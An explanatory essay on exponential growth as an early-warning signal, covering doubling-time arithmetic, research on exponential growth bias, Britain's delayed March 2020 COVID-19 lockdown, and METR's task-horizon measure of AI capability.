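# Exponential trends as early warnings: when decision-makers acted, when they did not, and what this suggests for AI task horizons

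## What makes an exponential trend a warning?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Infections grow this way in the first weeks of an epidemic, and so does a debt with compound interest. The number of components on a computer chip, the production of some ozone-depleting chemicals and emissions of carbon dioxide all grew roughly exponentially for long stretches of the twentieth century. More recently, the length of the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete has doubled every few months. An exponential trend can serve as an early warning because it is already under way while the quantity is still too small to hurt anyone, and simple arithmetic gives a date by which the quantity will be large if the growth continues. Decision-makers have acted on some of these warnings but not others.

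### Doubling times and deadlines

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) compares exponential growth with slower kinds. A manuscript that gains five pages a day grows linearly, to 5, 10, 15 and then 20 pages. A quantity that grows with the square of the elapsed time runs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. In a bacterial culture where every cell splits at regular intervals, growth is exponential because the increase at each step is proportional to the number of cells already there, and the series is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The squares are larger from the second term to the sixth, but the bacteria overtake them at the seventh, 64 to 49, and stay ahead. This slow start is one reason people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

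If x₀ is the size of the quantity today and T is its doubling time (the time it takes to double), then its size after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

The starting value x₀ and the doubling time T determine the whole curve. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to judge by eye. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. For this reason, people who follow such quantities usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, a slowdown appears as a bend, and the slope gives the doubling time.

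Now let L be a danger level, the size at which the quantity starts to do serious harm. Setting x(t) equal to L and solving for t gives the time left:

t = T · log₂(L/x₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the quantity reaches its danger level. A quantity at 1% of that level has to grow a hundredfold, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. With a doubling time of T, those doublings take about 6.6T.

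| Doubling time | Time left at 1% of the danger level | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 4 months | 27 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 30 years | 200 years | 100 years | 30 years |

A quantity at 1% of the level that would worry us could reach that level in three weeks or two centuries, depending on how fast it grows, so we can't judge urgency from the percentage alone.

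The formula also shows that errors in the doubling time matter most. The present size and the danger level are inside the logarithm, so if the estimate of either is off by a factor of two, the deadline moves by only one doubling time. The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so if it is off by a factor of two, the time left before the deadline is too.

### The latest moment to act

In a French riddle for children, a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover its pond on day 30, and the listener has to say when it covers half. The answer is day 29, which leaves the owner one day to save the pond. That is enough time if the owner can clear the lily at once. But if a gardener needs two days to come, the owner has to call when the lily covers only a quarter of the pond and most of the water still looks fine.

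The general rule follows in two steps. Call the response delay D: the time between deciding to act and the action's effect on the growing quantity. Someone who decides at time t can do nothing about the growth over the next D, during which the quantity multiplies by 2^(D/T). To stay below the danger level, x(t) · 2^(D/T) must be less than L. The latest safe moment to act is therefore while

x < L · 2^(−D/T)

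How far below a limit decision-makers must act depends only on the ratio of the response delay to the doubling time. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, fitted straight lines to the logarithm of daily confirmed cases in 18 European countries in the spring of 2020 and found that unchecked epidemics doubled about every 3 days. Physical distancing typically took at least 9 days to show an effect, long enough for three doublings, or an eightfold rise. A government that wanted to keep confirmed cases under a given level therefore had to act by the time they reached an eighth of it. When cases were at 1% of that level, they were about 20 days from reaching it, so the government had about 11 days to decide.

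Slower growth leaves more time to act, but only if the response is not slow as well. If a quantity doubles every 30 years and the remedy takes 10 years to work, the remedy can start as late as 79% of the danger level. If the quantity doubles every 4 months and the remedy takes two years, as a new law or inspectorate might, it has to start by 1.6%. If that remedy takes three years, it has to start by 0.2%, so anyone who first notices the trend at 1% is already too late.

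Farmers have worked with a rule like this for a long time. Guidance on pests separates two levels, which CropWatch's *The Economic Injury Level and the Economic Threshold in IPM* sets out (IPM is integrated pest management). The economic injury level is the smallest number of insects whose damage costs as much as controlling them. The economic threshold is the density at which to treat the field so that a growing population never gets that far. It is always the lower of the two, and farmdoc daily, an agricultural outlet at the University of Illinois, explains the gap as lead time, which depends among other things on how fast the pest multiplies. A farmer who commits beforehand to spraying at that density has set a trigger: a level of an indicator at which a decision-maker has committed in advance to a stated action. (An indicator is the quantity that people measure and extrapolate, as distinct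 from the harm they take it to foretell.)

The rule is stricter in practice for two reasons. First, measurements are always somewhat old. *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (jefftk, 2023), which models epidemic detection, points out that the disease keeps spreading between infection and the moment anyone draws a conclusion, and that the response adds a further delay, so detection cannot use up all the time available. If the latest reading is d days old, D in the formula becomes D + d. (The 9 days that Pellis and colleagues found already include the lag from infection to a positive test, because they measured the effect on confirmed cases.) Second, the formula assumes that the action stops growth completely once it takes effect. Many measures only lengthen the doubling time, and those have to start earlier still.

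If a quantity doubles every T days, a delay of w days multiplies it by 2^(w/T). American COVID-19 cases were doubling at least every two and a half days in early March 2020, and an article in The Conversation estimated that each eight-day delay meant roughly ten times as many cases and deaths.

### Growth rate, ceiling and harm

All of this assumes that T and L are known and that growth will continue. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is good evidence for only one of these assumptions.

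That one is the rate of growth, which can be measured despite many flaws in the data. As Pellis and colleagues note, constant under-reporting doesn't change the observed growth rate: if tests find one infection in ten every week, reported cases are lower but grow just as fast. Under-reporting does hide the true level, however. If only one infection in ten is found, the true epidemic is 3.3 doublings ahead of the reported one, which at a 3-day doubling time brings the deadline ten days closer. Early estimates of the growth rate can also be badly wrong. The first published doubling times for COVID-19 were mostly 5 to 7 days. A planner who believed 6 days, with a 9-day response delay, would have thought it safe to wait until cases reached 35% of the danger level. If cases were actually doubling every 3 days, they would then have peaked at nearly three times the danger level.

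The ceiling is much harder to know. Nothing doubles forever, and Teichman and Zamir observe that in closed systems exponential growth often turns into an S-shape, as when a virus runs short of people it has not yet infected. The standard description is the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling prevents the harm only if it lies below L. Early data cannot settle whether it does, because a logistic curve is almost exponential at the start.

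A warning also depends on how the indicator relates to the harm. For crop pests, field studies have linked insect numbers to lost yield, so L is a number in a published table. Few other cases have such a well-measured link. People may agree about the trend but disagree by a factor of ten about the level at which harm begins, or disagree about whether the indicator leads to harm at all. The importance of a factor-of-ten disagreement again depends on the doubling time. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take a century if the indicator doubles every 30 years but only ten days if it doubles every 3 days. The disagreement is well worth resolving in the first case, while in the second, resolving it may take longer than the ten days at stake. Faster growth does not reduce doubt about whether the indicator leads to harm at all.

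### From signal to action

A warning can fail even when the measurement is good. PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats* gives the example of SARS, a lethal respiratory disease related to COVID-19, which it says was identified early, in December 2002. Health officials held no public press conference until 11 February 2003, and little action followed until April. International rules at the time required countries to report only listed diseases, and a new virus was not on the list. PreventionWeb blames the delay on bureaucracy, secrecy and weak accountability rather than a failure of detection.

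A warning counts as acted on only if three things happened. First, a decision-maker, or someone close to one, saw the growth and not just the latest figure. Second, the decision-makers believed the trend, meaning they expected the growth to continue. Third, they made a decision in time, and it required giving something up.

"Costly" excludes speeches, committees and calls for more research, which people can easily support without believing the forecast. A costly action may take money, lose votes or restrict people's freedoms. "In time" means before the harm itself forced the decision. A government acts on the trend if it closes schools at a few hundred cases because of where cases are heading, but not if it closes them because hospitals are already full. Belief is the hardest of the three steps to establish afterwards because nearly everyone remembers having been worried, so budgets and plans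 from the period are better evidence than memoirs.

The test is deliberately modest. A decision can pass it and still come after the latest safe moment, be too weak, or turn out to have been unnecessary because the growth would have stopped by itself.

### The task horizon

For AI, the indicator is the task horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour jobs. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the length.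 One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies. AI systems then tried the same tasks, about eight times each. For each system, the researchers fitted a logistic curve relating the chance of success, p, to task length: p = σ(β · (log h − log t)). Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon.

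METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and the time they take is not part of the calculation. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since anyone could divide them among a thousand people. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) warns that a system's horizon does not mean one can delegate all shorter tasks to it, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of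 98% or more.

As with under-reported infections, the growth rate is more certain than the level. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Much of that error is common to all the systems, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar result by allowing for uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

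Task horizons also differ from counts of infections or measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task horizon is a statistical estimate tied to a particular set of tasks, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and METR's method does not build it in, because release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. But they found that equal ratios between horizons need not be equal steps in difficulty. Tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time they take people rises from about 2 minutes to 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much easier tenfold gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

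## How do people misjudge exponential growth?

Most people underestimate exponential growth, often by a factor of ten or more, because they project it as nearly a straight line. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. Warnings may therefore fail because decision-makers see the current figures but not how fast they will grow. Teichman and Zamir think the bias helped delay the responses to COVID-19 and climate change. The evidence for the bias is strong, but most of it comes from students and members of the public answering questionnaires. There is much less evidence that the bias makes officials act late.

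### The pollution index

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five successive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. The figures are rounded powers of e (about 2.718), so the index grows by roughly that factor each year. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives 22,026 as the best answer for the same series. Someone who added the last increase, 93, five more times would answer 613.

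Teichman and Zamir report that in some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. (They put the correct figure at 25,000, but that number comes from a separate question, which asked when pollution would reach that level.) The index would pass a tenth of the correct figure, about 2,200, in less than three years, and reach the full figure in five. People did no better when they estimated each year in turn or saw a graph instead of numbers.

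In 2022, Hanjo Hamann pointed out flaws in the experiment. The series isn't strictly exponential (the ratio between successive years varies from 2.3 to 2.9), and air pollution need not grow exponentially, so a participant could reasonably have expected a different pattern. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but note that many later experiments, with other designs and subjects, found the same bias.

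When the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people's low guesses fit a rule that multiplies by α·e^(βb) instead. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that α is usually 1 or a little above, while β is typically below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so a person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and ends up at about 400. This is equivalent to assuming a doubling time five times as long as the real one.

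The formula fits people's answers, but they may not be using it to reach them. When two other psychologists, Christandl and Fetchenhauer, asked participants to describe their thinking, about a third had just multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if the growth were linear. Others did the same and then added an amount for compounding that was usually too small, and some guessed.

### Data, rewards and training

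Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same stretch of growth, for instance from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers made guesses about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the first few differences in a series, which are smaller when the points lie closer together. The students who saw three numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing to name a large number. If this holds outside the laboratory, daily figures on a growing danger would look less alarming than weekly ones.

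People extend an exponential series more accurately when it falls than when it rises, so inverting a rising series helps. Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of population growth, which people might understand better from the falling number of square miles per person.

Teichman and Zamir review several other remedies. Prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on the questions without improving their answers, and raising the top reward from $15 to $75 had no effect. In one experiment, people told to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people who had to do without them. People therefore seem to err mainly by choosing the wrong calculation rather than by making arithmetic mistakes. Advanced students of economics and business still underestimated growth, though less than other students did.

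Practice with quick feedback works better. In one study, participants predicted the next number in a series 100 times, seeing the right answer after each attempt, and their predictions were very accurate. Israelis estimated the effects of inflation better than Canadians, possibly because hyperinflation had given them constant feedback. Officials who face a new danger have had no such practice, and they usually need forecasts that reach much further ahead than the next data point.

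### Estimates of COVID-19 cases

During the pandemic, researchers could test the bias on a danger that people were following every day. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The averaged guesses lay close to a straight line, which is a fair approximation over so short a period. When cases double every three days, they grow about 2.5-fold from the first day to the fifth, and a straight line between those two points is only about 10% too high in the middle.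 The more serious error was that the participants' line was too flat. Some of that may have come from uncertainty, since people who don't remember the figures and guess near the middle every time will also produce too flat a line.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's emphasis on the low number of early cases, while Teichman and Zamir suggest motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to support a conclusion one already favours. Under either explanation, the error is not purely arithmetical.

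The second study tested a correction. Half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates for the past week followed the real curve more closely than the control group's, though they still fell short, and they were more supportive of social distancing (P = 0.019). But they may have been more supportive because the doubling rate alarmed them, not because they understood exponential growth any better.

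The third study avoids this problem, because everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. The control group directly estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. The other group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so each step was a single doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher, or 2.7 times the control group's. At a three-day doubling time, that gap equals a little over four days of growth. The stepwise group also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024).

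For support, Lammers and colleagues report only P values, which indicate that a difference is unlikely to be chance but not how large it is. A replication, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021), gives a better idea of the size. It tested 124 German political science students in November 2020, after politicians and newspapers had been talking about exponential growth for months. All read that the United States had 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April, which would be 1.6 million after five more doublings. One group also received a hint to double the number every three days, with space to write down the intermediate steps. Its average estimate was 142% higher than the average without the hint.

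The same group rated limits on social contacts about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. The two groups did not differ significantly on closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. The result for contact limits is fragile because its P value was 0.037 on one test and 0.013 on another, while the usual correction for testing four measures would require 0.0125 or lower. The study also had so few students that it could have missed modest effects on the other three measures. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10–15% of participants in the American data answered carelessly, and random answers in this task push the average up.

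Together, the two experiments are good evidence that working in steps raises people's estimates a lot. The effect on support for restrictions is probably real but small, and may be limited to measures obviously linked to the spread of the virus.

### Doubling times and time gained

The wording of the question matters at least as much as any instruction. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. It ran on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed. The students read about a hypothetical epidemic in a country with 974 cases. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day, doubling every 3 days. With countermeasures, they would grow by 9% a day, doubling every 8 days. Half the students saw growth rates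 and the other half saw doubling times. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Everyone had to answer without a calculator.

The table shows the median answers and the percentage of students who underestimated the growth. In the rows on cases avoided and days gained, the percentage is for students who underestimated the benefit of slowing the growth.

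| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, with measures | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, no measures | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million cases, with measures | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
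| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

The error in the first row would lead a government to act too late. A rise from 974 to 15,000 cases in 30 days implies that cases double every 7.6 days instead of every 3. Given the 9-day response delay of Europe's distancing measures, a government that believed this would think it safe to wait until cases reached 44% of the danger level. Cases would then peak at about three and a half times the danger level. The students who saw doubling times gave a median answer of 256,000, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 days. A government that believed this would wait until cases reached 19% of the danger level, and cases would then exceed that level by half.

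Students who estimated times did far better, and their median answer for uncontrolled growth was exactly right. This is partly because the same misconception produces a smaller error in time than in cases. Someone who thinks that cases double every 6 days instead of every 3 will say 60 days instead of 30, but 31,000 cases instead of a million. That can't fully explain the difference, because students who estimated times were also less likely to underestimate the growth at all (42% did so instead of 90% with growth rates, and 21% instead of 67% with doubling times). An official who asks how long it will take to reach the danger level is therefore likely to get a better intuitive answer than one who asks how many cases there will be next month.

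Students did worst when asked how many cases the measures would avoid. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second analysis of the same experiment, compared each student's answer with the difference between that student's own estimates with and without measures. The two figures should be equal. Among students whose figures differed, 75% of those who saw growth rates and 66% of those who saw doubling times gave a lower answer than their own estimates implied. People thus underestimate the benefit of slowing growth even more than they underestimate the growth itself. This matters for policy because governments usually have to choose between faster and slower growth, and rarely have the option of stopping it.

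Knowing about the bias did not protect students from it. At the end, 83% of those who saw growth rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times said that most other participants had guessed too low, but most had made the same mistake themselves when they estimated uncontrolled growth. Schonger and Sele recommend that people who see a growth rate in the news use the rule of 72, which means dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period to get the approximate doubling time. For example, something that grows 9% a day doubles in about 8 days.

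### Linear and logarithmic charts

A logarithmic chart might make exponential growth easier to extrapolate by turning the curve into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, and they extended the linear ones precisely and almost without bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) hypothesizes that logarithmic charts let people use this skill on epidemics.

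After extending the line on a logarithmic chart, the reader still has to convert its height into a quantity, and someone can extend the line correctly without appreciating how many more people will be ill. A logarithmic chart is well suited to showing when a line will cross a danger level, which is also the kind of question the Swiss students answered best.

### Officials and experts

Researchers often extend these findings to people in power. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023) write in *Is my visualization better than yours?* that government officials as well as the public tended to misperceive the growth of COVID-19. But an official may forecast the growth correctly and still wait because voters would object or the measures are expensive, so a late decision is not in itself evidence of the bias.

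Few studies have tested officials directly. Teichman and Zamir's review mentions one, a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria whose subjects included members of the Pennsylvania Joint Conservation Committee. Lammers and colleagues cite the same experiment among those that found the bias in people with mathematical training or relevant experience. The results from the Swiss students, many of them in law or medicine, are perhaps the next best evidence, since some of these students may one day run ministries and hospitals. However, their median age was 23, and they did not yet have that experience.

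Professional forecasting also differs from intuition. The Leiden students had 20 seconds for each problem. An epidemiologist with several days of data fits a curve and lets a computer extend it, which removes the error that these experiments measure. Measurement errors remain, such as the wrong doubling time that misled British advisers in March 2020. Intuition can still come in later, when a minister has to decide whether to believe the forecast. Overconfidence makes this more likely, since, as Lammers and colleagues note from earlier research, the people who understand exponential growth least are especially sure of their forecasts.

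The bias could also delay a government whose members understood the growth. Teichman and Zamir point out that politicians answer to voters, and voters who expect slow growth will resent burdensome measures against it. They concede that nobody has separated the effect of voters' bias from that of the politicians' own, and that strong causal claims about policy are impossible. If nearly everyone has the bias, it also cannot by itself explain why some decision-makers acted on a trend when others who saw much the same curve did not.

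### From estimates to decisions

The COVID-19 experiments measured participants' opinions with a questionnaire right after they made their estimates. Neither Lammers and colleagues nor Jäckle and Ettensperger checked whether people with higher estimates then met fewer friends, or whether they would have closed a school or a business.

The best evidence on real decisions comes from household finance, where savings and debts grow through compound interest. Teichman and Zamir report that people with a stronger bias borrow more, save less and build up fewer assets. One large survey found the link with retirement savings even after controlling for cognitive ability, financial literacy and demographic differences. These are correlations, so something else about these people may explain both the bias and the low savings. A field experiment in rural China provides stronger evidence of cause and effect,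 because pension contributions rose after the researcher taught villagers about compound interest. So correcting the error can change financial decisions, at least when people bear the cost and receive the benefit themselves.

Teaching people about exponential growth may not change their decisions for long. A meta-analysis of 201 estimates of the effects of financial education found that it can influence decisions made soon afterwards but has almost no effect in the long run. If the same is true of teaching about other exponential trends, a course would help officials little years later. Showing them the doubling time and the date when the trend is expected to reach a dangerous level would be more useful when they have to decide.

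## Why did some governments act on early COVID-19 growth while others waited?

In March 2020, advisers told British ministers that COVID-19 cases were doubling every five or six days. The real figure was about three days, so the date they gave ministers was too late. That error explains only part of the delay. The government had done little in February, before anyone was arguing over the doubling time, and it hesitated again in the autumn, when its advisers had far better data. Taiwan and South Korea acted much sooner, using tests, tracing and border checks they had prepared after earlier epidemics. New Zealand and India lacked those preparations but still locked down when they had only a few hundred known cases.

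### January and February in Britain

SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired it. A subgroup called SPI-M-O handled the modelling. On 23 January, the Chinese authorities began to lock down Wuhan and the surrounding province.

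Heather Hallett, the retired judge in charge of the public inquiry into Britain's response, called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025. By then, advisers knew that the virus had left China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. Ministers took comfort from misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic.

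Governments could also have known roughly how deadly the virus was. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) describes how his modelling group at Imperial College London estimated this. About 18% of confirmed cases in China were dying, but the count left out most mild infections. Between 29 January and 8 February, 12 flights took foreigners home from Wuhan, and everyone on board was tested, whether or not they felt ill. The group used the share who tested positive to estimate that about 1% of the city had been infected at the peak, so the official count was catching only about 1 infection in 19. Adjusting the 18% for the missed infections gave a death rate of 0.8–0.9% among everyone infected. Later studies of Britain's first wave put the rate between 0.9% and about 1.6%.

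The group had this estimate on 10 February. Some members of SAGE doubted it, or didn't want to rely on a single team, and SAGE didn't propose 1% as a planning assumption until the end of the month. It signed off the full set of assumptions on 10 March, four weeks after the group had the estimate. If cases double every three days, they double more than nine times in four weeks.

Even then, officials called the figure part of a "reasonable worst case", in which the virus infected up to 80% of the population and a death rate of 1% meant roughly half a million deaths. Ferguson regarded this scenario as the likely outcome if nothing changed. He suspects that the label encouraged people in government to think that reality would be milder, even though they had the figures.

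Meanwhile the government was trying to keep the virus out. It tested mainly people with symptoms who had come from a list of affected places, so its case count was a poor measure of spread within Britain. From late January, Ferguson and John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, argued repeatedly that these measures would delay an epidemic by a few days at most. On 21 February Ferguson warned Whitty and Vallance by email that Britain needed a strategy for local spread. Whitty did not accept that local spread was inevitable and thought it too early to give up on containment. On 27 February Ferguson estimated that there was a more than 95% chance the virus was already spreading in the country.

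### Why the advisers did not plan for a lockdown

British planners had long expected to mitigate a pandemic, slowing it and lowering its peak without trying to stop it. The alternative, suppression, requires cutting R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1 so that the epidemic shrinks. Ferguson cannot recall any discussion with British or American officials before 2020 about suppressing a pandemic for many months once it had spread widely.

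On 25 February his group gave SAGE simulations that combined school and university closures, home isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine for their households and a 75% cut in contacts outside home, school and work, all for six months. Some combinations were potentially strong enough to bring R below 1. But the results included only the number of people with symptoms, because the group had not yet added hospital beds and deaths to the model.

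Whitty's immediate objection was that strong measures might push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. The simulations supported this concern because nearly everyone would still be susceptible when the measures ended. Cases would then take off again, so a very effective lockdown could delay the peak without making it smaller. SAGE therefore asked for more work on flattening the curve without causing a second peak. This was a reasoned case for letting exponential growth continue, but it depended on no vaccine arriving before people tired of the restrictions, and Britain began vaccinating in December 2020.

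The advisers' February simulations included measures severe enough to count as suppression, so some accounts slightly overstate the case when they say that the advisers did not model a lockdown until mid-March because they thought it unacceptable. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, quotes Edmunds as saying that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail. "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable," he told the Inquiry, and so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. The modellers guessed which measures would be politically acceptable, and ministers then chose from the options the modellers had studied. Hallett blames the government for not telling its scientists what it was trying to achieve or what it had ruled out.

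### Fifteen days or nine

On 3 March SAGE saw the first projections of hospital demand and deaths under different measures. On 13 March NHS representatives said that patients would exceed hospital capacity many times over in every mitigation scenario so far. By then it was also clear that Britain had several times as many cases as the advisers had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March. On 16 March it advised whole households to quarantine if one member fell ill and asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 18 March it announced school closures.

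That same day, Whitty sent the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a paper on how long London's hospitals could hold out, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published extracts from it. COVID-19 patients were in just over 100 of London's 800 intensive-care beds. Whitty wrote that numbers were doubling every 5–6 days and that the beds would be full in 15 days. Filling them would take about three doublings, so his estimate matches a doubling time of five days. If numbers were doubling every three days, the beds would be full in nine days.

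Six days matter a great deal here because of the response delay. Someone who catches the virus today may not need intensive care for two weeks or more, and Whitty told ministers on 20 March that it would take two to three weeks to see whether a measure had worked. Suppose the delay is 14 days. With a five-day doubling time, the government has to act before about 115 of the 800 beds are in use. With a three-day doubling time it has to act before about 32 are. So at 100 beds, ministers who believed the longer estimate had about a day left, while on the shorter one the latest safe moment had passed five days earlier. (This leaves out any effect of the restrictions already in force, as Whitty's own calculation did.)

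The NHS added beds quickly. On 21 March it was aiming for 2,800 ventilated beds in London and another 300 in private hospitals, nearly four times the original number. But four times as many beds covers only two doublings in the number of patients, which would take six days if the number doubled every three days.

### When did the advisers change the estimate?

Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE's advice changed because its modellers saw cases doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. In his evidence to the Inquiry, he dated the revised estimate to the weekend of 14–15 March, though documents from the time give later dates. If he is right, ministers had an urgent warning on 16 March and took another week to act on it fully.

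| Date in March 2020 | Who gave the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | SAGE, in its minutes | 5–6 days |
| 16 | Vallance, at a press conference | about 5 days |
| 18 | SAGE, in its minutes | 5–7 days |
| 18 | Whitty, in his paper to Johnson | 5–6 days |
| 20 | SPI-M-O, for intensive-care patients | 3–5 days |
| 20 | Whitty, to ministers | 4–5 days |
| 21 | Vallance, to ministers | slightly under 5 days |
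| 23 | SAGE, for intensive-care patients | 3–4 days |
| 23 | Vallance, to ministers | 3–5 days |

Minutes taken on the day are better evidence than recollections months or years later, and they suggest that the shorter estimate of the doubling time arrived between 20 and 23 March. Vallance may have conflated two discoveries. In mid-March the advisers learned that they had underestimated the size of the epidemic, which was the starting value for their projections. If true cases were four times the estimate, the deadline was two doubling times closer than they had thought, which alone was reason enough to change the advice on 16 March. They corrected the growth rate about a week later.

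The distinction matters for judging who was responsible for the last week of delay. On 18 March SAGE thought school closures, combined with the other measures, could bring R below 1, but it wasn't certain they would. The advisers were recommending faster action than before, but the papers don't show them demanding an immediate lockdown that ministers then refused. For most of that week the scientists and politicians used the same mistaken doubling time.

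Better figures were available. British hospitals had 55 COVID-19 patients in intensive care on 16 March and 335 five days later, a doubling time of just under two days. Some of the rise may have come from more complete reporting. At the ministers' meeting on 21 March, someone objected that the doubling time in their briefing did not match the rate at which deaths and intensive-care cases were doubling. Pellis and colleagues later found that British confirmed cases had followed the European pattern, with a doubling time of just under three days for nine days after the first national measure on 13 March.

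The estimates of 5–7 days had come largely from the first studies of Wuhan, which had little data and took some of their assumptions from SARS. Pellis and colleagues also think that scientists and journalists paid too much attention to R₀, the value of R at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune and no measures are in place. Ministers can learn from R₀ how much transmission has to fall, but not how soon, because it doesn't measure how quickly people infect others. If each person infects 2.2 others, an epidemic may double every 7.4 days if those infections happen slowly, or about every 3.5 days if they happen fast.

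On 18 March, SAGE noted that reliable data on the existing measures would take two to three weeks, too long to help with decisions about further ones. Whitty suggested looking at compliance, since those figures would come in sooner. The figures were discouraging, and on 22 March the mayor of London wrote, in a letter quoted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, that shopping areas had been busy all weekend and people were ignoring the advice. The next evening, Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

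By then Britain had 6,650 confirmed cases and 335 reported deaths, but its hospitals were still coping. At a meeting that day, ministers were told not to take false comfort from this, because demand for critical care would grow exponentially. The lockdown therefore counts as acting on the trend, because the government took an extremely costly step based on where the numbers were heading. But it came after the point Whitty had described as the last safe one for the hospitals, and after many deaths had become unavoidable.

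### What a week's delay cost

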